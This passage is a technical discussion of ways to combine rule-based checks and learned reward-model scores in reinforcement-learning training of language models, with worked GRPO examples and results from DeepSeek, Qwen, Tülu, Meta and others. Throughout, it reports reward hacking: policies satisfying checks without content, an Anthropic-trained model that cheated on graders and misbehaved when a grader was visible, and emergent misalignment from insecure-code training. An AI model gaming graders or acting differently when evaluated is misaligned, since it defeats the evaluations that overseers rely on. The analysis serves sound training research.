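reward = c if the prompt is verifiable, s otherwise

This method assumes that the developer can sort the prompts correctly in advance, and that one kind of score is enough for each prompt. The second assumption fails for the letter to a landlord, because a reward model alone may miss a wrong rent figure and a program can't judge politeness. An advantage is that c and s don't need a common scale under GRPO, because GRPO never compares answers to different prompts.

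DeepSeek trained its chat model DeepSeek-V3 this way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), rules scored answers to checkable mathematics and programming problems, much as they later did for R1, and a reward model scored everything else. If a question had a correct answer that could be worded in many ways, the reward model checked whether the response matched it. For creative writing, the reward model scored the response using only the question and the response itself.

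Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in a similar way, in two stages. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) first describes training on 3,995 problems with checkers, which raised the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and used three types of reward. Rules scored tasks such as following precise instructions and keeping to a format. For questions with a reference answer but no fixed wording, an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters compared the response with the reference. A preference reward model scored open-ended requests.

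The largest Qwen3 model scored 8.03 on WritingBench, compared with 7.71 for DeepSeek-R1, and 84.6 on Creative Writing v3, compared with 85.5 for DeepSeek-R1. These scores show that the method is compatible with good writing, but not how much it helped, because the two models differ in much more than their rewards.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, looks more closely at prompts that have no rule to score them. The researchers trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Programs scored some tasks, for example by running code. A generative reward model, which is a language model trained to judge answers, scored the others by comparing each answer with a reference. It gave scores from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the answer was as good as the reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference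 was a known correct answer. For the other tasks, which had no correct answer, the researchers sampled several answers from the supervised model and used the one that a Bradley-Terry reward model scored highest.

In a first run on six million prompts, overall test scores peaked around step 3,500 and then fell. Answers to about 90% of the newly collected prompts scored above 0.5, which should have meant that they were better than their references. The researchers read them and found that many high-scoring answers were worse than the references, and that reward hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores. They concluded that scoring by program resisted hacking best, followed by comparison with a known correct answer, and then comparison with a sampled answer. The paper reports that coding scores rose throughout the run, but it describes mathematics scores in one place as improving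 steadily and in another as improving and then declining.

The creative prompts got the least reliable of the three rewards, and choosing the reward by prompt did not make it more reliable. To address this, the researchers changed the prompts instead of the reward. They kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, trained on coding and mathematics first, and gained 1.1 points over their baseline on one of their test sets.

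### Adding the scores

A developer who wants both scores to count for the same answer can add them:

reward = c + w × s

The weight w sets how much extra learned score makes up for a failed check. If w is 1, it takes one point. A developer who adds the two rewards this way assumes that this amount is right for every prompt and will stay right as training changes the answers. To choose a sensible w, the developer has to know how widely the learned scores vary, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix in advance.

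*AutoRule* (2025) uses a plain sum of a reward model's score and the share of a list of rules that the answer satisfies, minus a KL penalty. A language model extracts the rules, and a model judge decides whether an answer satisfies each one. *AutoRule* calls this share a rule-based reward, but it comes from a model, so it is a learned reward that a policy may be able to hack. *AutoRule* argues that a yes-or-no question about a single rule leaves less room for hacking than an overall score does, which is plausible, but a model still has to judge the answer, even if the task is easier.

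The rules in *AutoRule* add at most 1 point to the reward, when an answer satisfies all of them. If the reward model's scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a 1-point gap between two answers means that people choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. A 3-point gap in the reward model's scores would outweigh all the rules combined.

This hypothetical example shows how a sum behaves under GRPO. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a problem. The first two are right and the last two are wrong, so c is 1, 1, 0 and 0. The learned scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so a wrong answer has the highest score. With w at 1, the rewards are 1.2, 1.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.51, so the advantages are about 0.88, 1.07, −1.27 and −0.68. Training therefore makes both right answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely.

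Suppose the reward model's scores are ten times larger. The rewards become 3, 4, 1 and 4. The last answer, which is wrong, now ties with the better right answer at an advantage of 0.82, and the other right answer gets 0. Training therefore encourages a wrong answer and doesn't encourage one of the right ones. A developer who noticed the problem could undo it by setting w to 0.1.

Mixing the scores can also fail in practice. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested it with a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on final answers alone gave an average accuracy of 37.2%. Mixing in the process scores lowered this to 35.3%, and the policy's choice of words quickly became almost deterministic, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. The process scores still contained useful information,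 since using them only to filter the training answers raised accuracy to 40.2%.

### Making the learned score depend on the check

A gate counts the learned score only if the answer passes the check:

reward = c × s

A gate gives an answer 0 if it fails a check, however good it is otherwise. This makes sense when nothing can make up for failing, as when a program has to run, but not when the check often rejects good answers.

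In the four-answer example, the gated rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0. The table compares the resulting GRPO advantages with those from the summed rewards.

| Method | Right, s = 0.2 | Right, s = 0.3 | Wrong, s = 0.1 | Wrong, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.88 | 1.07 | −1.27 | −0.68 |
| Sum, learned scores ten times larger | 0 | 0.82 | −1.63 | 0.82 |
| Gate | 0.58 | 1.35 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
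| Gate, learned scores ten times larger | 0.58 | 1.35 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Multiplying the learned scores by ten does not affect the gate, so the developer has no weight to tune. The wrong answers also all get the same advantage, regardless of their learned scores.

However, the gap between the two right answers is almost four times as large as under the sum. If the first answer's learned score were 0.01 instead of 0.2, its advantage would be −0.53, close to the −0.60 that the wrong answers would then get. Training would make this right answer less likely because of its low learned score. If the learned score were negative, a right answer would get a lower reward than a wrong one.

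A gate therefore needs positive learned scores with a meaningful zero, but raw Bradley-Terry scores can be negative and their zero is arbitrary. A simple fix is to use c × (1 + s), so that passing the check earns some reward by itself. The advantages in the example then become 0.92, 1.08, −1.00 and −1.00.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) gate a score learned from human demonstrations. The score comes from a discriminator, a model trained to estimate the probability that a person wrote a given answer. The reward is this probability if the answer passes the rule-based check and 0 otherwise. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so they meet the researchers' two conditions for a gated score, that it be positive and bounded. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so it can learn to recognise new patterns in the policy's answers.

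They first tried this on bug fixing, with 22,000 faulty programs and their human-written fixes. The gated policy's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with a reward based only on the tests. The policy trained only on the tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction in its prompt not to, whereas the gated policy made small changes like those of human programmers. A policy trained only on the discriminator's score also made small changes, but its accuracy didn't improve.

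For stories, the check was a model judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. During training, it compared each of the policy's stories with one that a Reddit user had written for the same prompt, and the policy's story passed if the judge preferred it. The discriminator saw a compressed description of each story, which discouraged it from relying on superficial differences in wording. When a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, compared stories written for 200 new prompts, the policy's win rate against the human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone also raised the win rate, but the stories became less varied and less like human ones.

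This is encouraging evidence for writing, but not for rule-based rewards, because both of the rewards multiplied together were learned. A flaw in the judge could let bad stories through. The 22% is also well below the 50% at which the policy would match the Reddit writers.

Damani and colleagues say that the gate naturally prioritises correctness, which is true of a single answer because a wrong one gets no reward. Over many answers, however, a policy can still give up some correctness for a better learned score, because its average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average learned score of the answers that pass. For example, a policy that passes 60% of the time with an average score of 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.30, the same as one that passes 50% of the time with an average score of 0.6.

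Some developers do the reverse of gating and use the learned score only when the rule-based check fails. *BaseReward* (2025), which trains models that handle both images and text, first looks for an exact match with the reference answer. If there is no match, it applies the sigmoid function to the learned score, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. This assumes that the rule's main fault is rejecting right answers, and that the reward model can score those answers correctly. In *BaseReward*'s experiments, the combination improved the policy more consistently than either reward did alone. But a wrong answer with a learned score of 4 would get 0.98, almost as much as an exact match could earn, so the method relies heavily on the reward model not overrating wrong answers.

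### When every answer gets the same verdict

A learned score can have a large influence even when its weight is small. Suppose all four answers in the example are right and their learned scores are still 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. If the rewards are added, each answer's total is 1 + w × s, where w is the weight and s is the learned score. Subtracting the mean removes the 1 and leaves w × (s − mean of s). The standard deviation of the totals is w times the standard deviation of s, so dividing by it cancels w.

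The advantages are −0.45, 0.45, −1.34 and 1.34, whether w is 1 or 0.001, and the gate gives the same values. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this matters only if the rewards are nearly identical. The learned score alone determines which answers become more likely, and the update is as strong as it would be without the rule.

Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as a policy improves. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time and writes 16 answers per group, all 16 are correct in about 19% of groups. At a success rate of 99%, this rises to 85%. A developer might give the learned score a weight of 1% so that it only breaks ties, but most groups may be tied on problems the policy has mastered.

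Variants of GRPO that subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation behave differently. Their advantages in the all-correct group are w × (−0.05, 0.05, −0.15, 0.15), so the learned score has a thousand times less effect at a weight of 0.001 than at a weight of 1. A developer who copies a weight from one recipe to another therefore needs to check how each computes its advantages.

If every answer is wrong, the sum again separates the answers only by their learned scores, while the gate gives every answer 0 and provides no training signal. This lack of signal occurs in practice. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt at 42% of the problems in one mathematics dataset and 79% in a harder one. After one pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 39% and 78%.

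Agrawal and colleagues use a process reward model for these problems only. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, they train on the rule-based reward alone. If every answer is wrong, they train on the scores of the individual reasoning steps, so that the policy can learn from the more promising attempts. If every answer is right, they don't use the process reward model because the policy has already solved the problem. They report that average accuracy improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Their experiments were all in mathematics, where a right answer may need no further polish. For letters or essays, the learned score may be most useful when every response in a group passes the checks, but Agrawal and colleagues don't use it for those groups.

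Their method credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same answer. They prove that multiplying all of these sums for a prompt by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the advantages. They treat this as a protection, since a policy can't profit from a trick that raises all the sums equally. The same cancellation makes w useless in the all-correct group.

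### Confining the learned score to bands

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use the learned score to rank answers that got the same verdict, without letting it override the verdict. Their method, HERO, gives each verdict its own band of rewards:

failed: −α + 2α × (s − min) / (max − min)

passed: (1 − β) + 2β × (s − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum come from answers that share a prompt and a verdict. The failing answer with the lowest learned score gets −α, and the one with the highest gets α. Rewards for passing answers run from 1 − β to 1 + β. As long as α + β < 1, every passing answer earns more than every failing one.

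Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check. With these values, the rewards in the four-answer example are 0.95, 1.05, −0.05 and 0.05, and the advantages are 0.90, 1.09, −1.09 and −0.90. As with the gate, multiplying the learned scores by ten doesn't change these results. Unlike with the gate, a low learned score can't reduce a right answer's reward to the level of the wrong ones.

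The method assumes that answers in the upper band are better than those in the lower band, and that the reward model can rank the answers within each band. Tao and colleagues tested the first assumption on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The best rule accepted 68% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a low pass mark accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. An answer that passed the rule was therefore very likely to be right, but the rule would have put nearly a third of the right answers in the lower band.

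The evidence for the second assumption is less direct. Tao and colleagues measured how well the reward model separated right from wrong answers to the same prompt. The average score was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But HERO mostly uses the rule to separate right from wrong, so the reward model's ability to do this helps only with right answers that the rule rejected. The test doesn't show whether the reward model can tell a good correct solution from a mediocre one.

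The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 easy-to-check mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy on four easy-to-check tests and two hard-to-check ones.

| Reward used in training | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Rule alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

HERO also had the best average after training on hard-to-check problems or on a mixture, though its lead was sometimes under 2 points. With a different 8-billion-parameter model, it again had the best averages, but after training on easy problems it did worse than both alternatives on one of the hard tests. That test has only 250 problems, so a 3-point difference there means little.

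Tao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum, giving the rule a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Accuracy on the easy tests was between 55.9% and 58.7%, so adding the reward model's score brought almost no benefit over the rule alone. Scale may be part of the reason. The reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 40 in one of their other runs, and their description of the sum doesn't mention rescaling it. If they added the raw scores, the comparison shows that a badly scaled sum works poorly, as the four-answer example would predict, but it is weaker evidence about a carefully scaled one.

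The learned score was most useful among failing answers. When Tao and colleagues spread out the rewards of failing answers but gave every passing answer the same reward, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easy tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on harder ones. This fits with Agrawal and colleagues' decision to use learned scores only in groups where every answer fails.

When all the answers in a group pass, however, narrow bands don't limit the learned score. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels β just as it cancels w, and the advantages are again −0.45, 0.45, −1.34 and 1.34. The division would also cancel another part of HERO, a multiplier that gives more weight to prompts on which the learned scores vary widely, because the formula as written applies it equally to every reward in a group. The multiplier can have an effect only if the developer applies it after the division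 or leaves the division out. Tao and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on the easy tests from 60.8% to 62.0%, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check where their code applies it.

### Treating rules as constraints

Instead of assigning a value to passing a check, a developer can require it:

maximise: average s

subject to: every answer passes every check, and KL divergence stays below a limit

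This assumes that some policy can satisfy all the requirements at once. It also assumes that the checks are reliable enough to be requirements, since a policy has to satisfy a faulty check as strictly as a good one.

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, applied this idea at Meta to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a penalty for each violation and adjust the penalties during training. Xu and colleagues avoided this because the penalties take a lot of tuning. One of their methods turns the constraints into a gate:

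reward = sigmoid(s − s of a baseline answer) if the answer passes every check, 0 otherwise

The baseline is a stored answer to the same prompt. The sigmoid gives the estimated probability that people would prefer the new answer to the baseline, so the learned part of the reward always lies between 0 and 1 and has the same meaning for every prompt. This solves the problem of the missing zero but doesn't fully enforce the constraints. A passing answer that scores 3 points below the baseline gets only 0.05, so training favours it only slightly over an answer that breaks a rule. The method also penalises answers that the policy makes much more probable than the reference model did. Its update subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

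Xu and colleagues also chose rewards by prompt. They sorted their prompts into five tasks and assigned each task one of three reward models and a selection of checks. General chat, precise instructions, and mathematics and programming used the same helpfulness model. Programs checked mathematical answers, ran code and tested more than 30 kinds of precise instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs. Language models checked for unsafe content, false claims and refusals of harmless requests, so all the checks on facts and refusals in general chat were learned rather than rule-based.

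The table shows some of the results. "Best passing answer", another method from the same project, fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answer that passes every check. The first two rows come from model judges that compare chat answers, and the others show the percentage of programming problems solved.

| Test | Before | PPO | Gate | Best passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 |
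| Arena-Hard (harder chat) | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval, no worked examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 |
| HumanEval, four worked examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 |
| MBPP, no worked examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 |
| MBPP, four worked examples | 57 | 62 | 62 | 58 |

The model trained with PPO, which used one reward model for everything and no checks, failed almost all the programming tests when the prompt included no worked examples. Xu and colleagues call this severe reward hacking. With four examples in the prompt, the same model did about as well as the others, so it could still program. It had probably started presenting its code in a way the tests couldn't use, and a check that runs the code would catch this immediately.

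PPO differed from the gate in several ways, so the better comparison is Xu and colleagues' run with the gate's settings but none of the checks. In that run, performance on programming tests without examples began to collapse after about 180 steps, much as it had with PPO, and mathematics scores rose less than they did with the checks. This is good evidence that the checks prevented the collapse. Xu and colleagues reported this comparison only for programming and mathematics, so it doesn't show what the learned checks did for conversation.

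The chat results suggest that the choice of training method can matter more than the checks. The gate and the best-passing-answer method used the same reward models and checks, yet their AlpacaEval 2 scores differed by 17 points. The gate scored only about a point higher than PPO. It also refused fewer harmless requests than PPO (4% compared with 12%) but gave unsafe answers to more adversarial prompts (5% compared with 3%).

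### Normalising each reward separately

A sum goes wrong when one reward varies much more than the other. A developer can prevent this by converting each reward into an advantage before adding them:

A = w₁ × (c − mean of c) / std of c + w₂ × (s − mean of s) / std of s

The means and standard deviations come from the group of answers to one prompt. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses this method, GDPO, to train a model judge with several rewards. After adding the advantages, it subtracts the mean of the sums across the whole batch of prompts and divides by their standard deviation.

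Separate normalisation also preserves information that ordinary GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two answers. GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1 whether the first is better only in correctness or in both correctness and style. With separate normalisation and equal weights, the advantages before the batch step are +1 and −1 in the first case and +2 and −2 in the second, so an answer that is better in both gets a stronger update.

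The method assumes that a typical difference in one reward should have a fixed weight relative to a typical difference in the other, however large or small those differences were originally. Equal weights can be a poor choice. In the four-answer example, the normalised values are 1, 1, −1 and −1 for correctness and −0.45, 0.45, −1.34 and 1.34 for the learned scores. Adding them gives 0.55, 1.45, −2.34 and 0.34. The last answer is wrong but gets a positive value before the batch step, even though the original learned scores were small. The plain sum avoided this only because those scores varied less than correctness did. To match the plain sum's proportions with separate normalisation, the developer would set w₂ to about 0.22 times w₁.

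When the two rewards are normalised separately, multiplying the learned scores by ten has no effect. In a group where every answer is correct, the correctness part is zero and the learned part is still multiplied by w₂. Normalising over the batch doesn't cancel w₂ as long as other prompts in the batch have both right and wrong answers, because all the prompts share one standard deviation. Separate normalisation therefore keeps the weight from disappearing while still dividing by the standard deviation.

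Normalising each reward separately makes the learned score more sensitive to noise. If four answers have learned scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, normalisation turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In a plain sum, the original differences would hardly affect a group with both right and wrong answers. With separate normalisation they count fully in every group, so the policy may learn from differences smaller than the reward model's errors.

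## What a rule-based reward protects in a mixed run, and what it does not

The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general ones. Flattery does not affect a rule-based check such as whether code compiles, and evidence from R1 and later work suggests that a rule can protect the skill it measures as long as some answers still fail it. It does much less for the essays and conversations that a reward model scores in the same run.

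### DeepSeek-R1's mixed stage

DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. It used the trained model to generate solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, then started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on both sets. DeepSeek calls the resulting model Dev3, and a second stage of reinforcement learning turned it into R1.

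*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for this second stage as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

reasoning reward = accuracy reward + format reward

general reward = reward model's score + format reward

The sum describes a whole batch of prompts, and no single answer gets every term. An answer to a mathematics problem gets the reasoning reward and the language reward, which is the share of its reasoning written in the target language, but no helpfulness score. A poem isn't scored for accuracy, so it gets the helpfulness model's score plus the format and language rewards. DeepSeek therefore chose the main reward by prompt and added a small rule-based reward to every answer.

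The stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek introduced the general prompts and the reward models only in the last 400, because it had found that longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. It also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the policy chooses words, from 1 to 0.7, because higher temperatures had produced incoherent text at this stage.

Four hundred steps is a short run. DeepSeek kept most of its settings from the first stage, where each step used 32 prompts with 16 answers each. If it kept those numbers too, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 prompts, fewer than a fifth of the 66,000 general prompts it had collected, and the reward models scored at most about 205,000 answers. By comparison, rules scored 5.3 million answers for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

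DeepSeek used rule-based rewards alongside the reward models but still cut the preference training short, so it evidently didn't expect the rules to prevent reward hacking by themselves. In discussing R1's limitations, it says that for tasks without a reliable reward, it used human annotation to create supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

### The run in which coding got worse

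A plot in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* illustrates the danger. Over about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward rises while the policy solves fewer problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The plot's success-rate axis runs from 28% to 36%, so the rate fell by at most 8 percentage points. DeepSeek attributes the fall to systematic biases in the helpfulness model, saying that the policy learns to write answers the model overrates and that this can damage performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

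The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. It doesn't compare the helpfulness reward with people's opinions of the same answers, so it can't show that the policy's essays got worse. The policy may also have lost coding skill simply because it was trained on something else.

DeepSeek also doesn't say whether rule-based rewards were active in that run. If they were, they failed to prevent a decline even in coding, a skill they measure directly. If they weren't, coding may have declined because nothing in the run rewarded it, and adding rules might have prevented the decline. The plot is a good reason to be wary of long training against a helpfulness model, but it doesn't show whether adding rule-based rewards makes such training safe.

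### What R1 gained

The final run went much better. The table compares Dev3 with R1 on some of DeepSeek's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What scores the answers | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | Model judge | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (harder chat) | Model judge | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (precise instructions) | Program | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Program | 78.1 | 79.8 |
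| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Program | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Program | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | Program | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming) | Program | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Only three of the 21 scores that DeepSeek reports for both models fell, and the largest drop was 3.2 points, on a test of factual questions in Chinese. DeepSeek calls the gains in mathematics and code marginal and attributes this to the large amount of reasoning training in earlier stages. That description is fair for mathematics, but not for the 283-point rise in Codeforces rating.

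Coding therefore improved over the whole stage, unlike in the plotted run. However, the reward models were added only after 1,300 steps of training with rules alone, and those steps could account for all of the improvement. The policy may even have lost some coding skill in the last 400 steps. Scores from step 1,300 would show whether it did, but DeepSeek's comparison has only the start and end of the stage.

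The chat scores probably come mostly from the reward models, since rule-based training on reasoning doesn't seem to improve chat much. During the first stage of reinforcement learning, which had no reward models, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose only from 50.1 to 55.8 and the Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

But both chat benchmarks use a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to compare answers. DeepSeek had also used Arena-Hard's prompt format to have DeepSeek-V3 label the training pairs for the helpfulness reward model. R1 was therefore trained with a reward model that imitated one language model's judgments, then evaluated by another language model with much the same instructions. If both judges favour answers with a certain layout or tone, R1's scores would rise whether or not people prefer those answers too. DeepSeek tried to limit one such bias, the effect of length, by giving GPT-4 Turbo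 only R1's final response and not its reasoning.

Votes from people are better evidence. On 24 January 2025, about a week after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model in Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking, which is meant to separate the effect of an answer's content from that of its length, formatting and tone. R1's position therefore probably didn't depend mainly on length or neat formatting, which are among the easiest ways to exploit a reward model.

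The votes don't show how much the mixed stage contributed, because they compare R1 with other companies' models and not with Dev3. Arena users also ask about mathematics and code, where R1's rule-based training would have helped it. The ranking does suggest that 400 steps of preference training had not made R1's answers unpopular.

### What the rules cover

The argument for relying on rules in a mixed run is that if the reward model begins to favour bad answers, the policy will start to fail the rules' checks, and the lost reward will correct it. This works only if the rules cover whatever the reward model would damage and still separate good answers from bad ones late in training. Habits learned on general prompts must also not carry over to other prompts, where they would gradually weaken the skills the rules are supposed to protect.

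A rule can be very effective at protecting what it measures. DeepSeek tested its language rule on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language stayed consistent throughout training with the rule, whereas without it the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the rule.

Programming performance also held up with rule-based rewards in the Meta and ByteDance experiments described earlier, but ByteDance's rule for code didn't stop reward hacking on other prompts.

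On R1's general prompts, the rules covered only format and language. Suppose a user asks whether they were wrong to miss their sister's wedding for a football match. An answer could assure them that real fans would understand and still get full marks under both rules, as long as its reasoning was correctly tagged and in English. Only the reward model could lower its score.

Training on a rule can damage skills that the rule doesn't cover. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes taking a model already trained with DPO and training it further on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword. In the final 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Some other runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other benchmarks,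 which lowered their averages. Weakening the KL penalty, which let the policy move further from its starting point, usually lowered the average too.

This happened when no reward model supplied the reward. A developer who adds a rule-based reward for mathematics to protect a model's general quality is therefore adding another reward that can lower that quality.

### When most answers pass

As a policy improves, more of its answers pass the checks, and under GRPO a rule gives no training signal when every answer in a group passes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results on the MATH dataset give an idea of how soon this happens. Its accuracy quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels. During training, it rose from about 78% to 95% on the fourth level and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest.

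With 16 answers per problem, a policy with a 78% success rate gets every answer right in about 2% of groups, rising to 44% at a 95% success rate. This assumes that all the problems in a level are equally hard. If the policy nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others, even more groups will have identical verdicts.

In R1's mixed stage, the language reward can still separate the answers in a group when all of them are correct. Suppose all 16 solutions are correct, and 15 are written entirely in the target language while one is 99% in it. If nothing else differs, GRPO gives that one solution an advantage of −3.87. It would get the same advantage if it were the only wrong answer in the group, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference in size between the two reward gaps.

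When the main reward depends on the prompt, the reward model also gains influence over the batch as fewer reasoning groups contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose half the prompts are general and their learned scores always differ within a group. Ignoring the language reward, about 53% of the groups that provide a training signal come from general prompts if 90% of the reasoning groups contain both right and wrong answers, and 77% do if only 30% of them do. DeepSeek introduced its reward models after 1,300 steps of rule-based training, when the rules were probably separating fewer answers than at the start.

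This loss of influence is partly harmless, because a rule regains its effect as soon as answers begin to fail. If training on general prompts damages the policy's mathematics and its success rate drops from 99% to 90%, the share of groups containing a wrong answer rises from 15% to 81%, so the rule affects training much more often. A rule that most answers pass can still keep a skill from declining far if the developer includes enough prompts for that skill in every batch. It can't prevent changes that leave the final answer right, such as solutions becoming longer and more self-important.

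A rule and a reward model can also score the same answers, which the Tülu team tried on GSM8K. A correct final answer earned 10 points and a wrong one 0, and in some runs the team added a reward model's score to this. The team trained with PPO and compared rewards with and without the reward model's score at six strengths of the KL penalty, from 0.1 down to 0.001.

*Tulu 3* concludes, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM." The rule-based reward alone gave better results on GSM8K than the rule-based reward combined with the reward model's score. The runs with the added score were also noisier, especially in their average over all benchmarks.

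That advice is reasonable for grade-school mathematics, where the right number is nearly all that matters, but it is a weak guide to writing, where a rule would miss most of what matters. The test also covered only one set of problems, GSM8K, and a different weight or a better reward model might have done less harm. Still, adding the learned score made the results worse even though GSM8K has a nearly ideal rule, which is evidence against the idea that a reliable rule makes an added reward model harmless.

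### Rules can be gamed too

A rule can protect a skill only if a model needs that skill to pass it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives weak test suites for code as examples of rules that a model can pass without the skill, and Wen and colleagues' programming policy exploited this weakness.

The Tülu team found a purer case when training on precise instructions. With a weak KL penalty of 0.01, the policy optimised so heavily for the checks that its answers no longer contained meaningful content. The problem appeared even with a penalty ten times stronger, in a sample that the team presents as normal. The prompt asked for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs separated by dividers. The model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on to five, and never mentioned the pen.

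Readers would reject that answer, and a decent preference reward model would probably give it a very low score. A learned reward can therefore also protect a rule-based one by discouraging answers that satisfy a check in an unwanted way, as the discriminator did in Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment.

Much larger models also game their rewards. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of them easy to cheat on or badly designed. The resulting model, called Hacker Opus, hacked and cheated in dozens of documented cases. The rules were supposed to reward coding and similar skills, but the model learned to look for ways around the grader.

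### Whether habits spread

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the cheating spread to other kinds of request, and it spread only to other graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. But it would do such things if it was told in the prompt that its work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

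A 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues had the opposite result. After they trained a model to write insecure code, it became harmful in general, suggesting that a bored user try expired medicines and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. This did not happen if the user explained that the insecure code was for a cybersecurity class. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two experiments may have differed because cheating on a test may not lead a model to treat itself as a villain if its trainers plainly want it to pass. This is a guess, but it suggests that whether a habit spreads depends on how the model interprets the situation.

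Simple habits may spread more easily than elaborate cheating. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose argument the same blog discusses, distinguishes plans that take many steps from "reflexes", which are things a model does without reasoning about them, such as opening an answer about the stock market with a teaser. He suspects that reflexes carry over from training to all kinds of use, while elaborate cheating stays within the graded tasks that reward it. His evidence is his own daily work with recent models, in which he often saw the annoying style and never the elaborate cheating.

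If he is right, the condition that habits stay with the tasks where they were learned fails in the cases where it matters most for mixed runs. Padding, flattery and a confident tone are reflexes in his sense, and they are also the habits that reward models are most likely to encourage. A policy that learned them from essays would also use them in its explanations of mathematics, where a rule that checks only the final number would not penalise them.

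Training on one kind of prompt can also change performance on another. If the helpfulness model in DeepSeek's plotted run scored only general prompts, as it did in the final run, then training on those prompts came with a loss of programming skill. The Tülu team found a small effect in the other direction. After the 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and precise instructions, its score fell from 69.7% to 62.0% on a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Its average over six safety tests fell by less than 2 points. Some of the larger drop may be chance, because the jailbreak set has only 300 prompts.

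A developer might even want some habits to spread from one kind of prompt to another, so that training on mathematics makes a policy more careful in its essays. But a developer who also hopes that flattery learned on essays won't affect mathematics is assuming that good habits spread further than bad ones. None of these experiments gives much reason to expect that.

### How a new reward weakened an old one in GPT-4o

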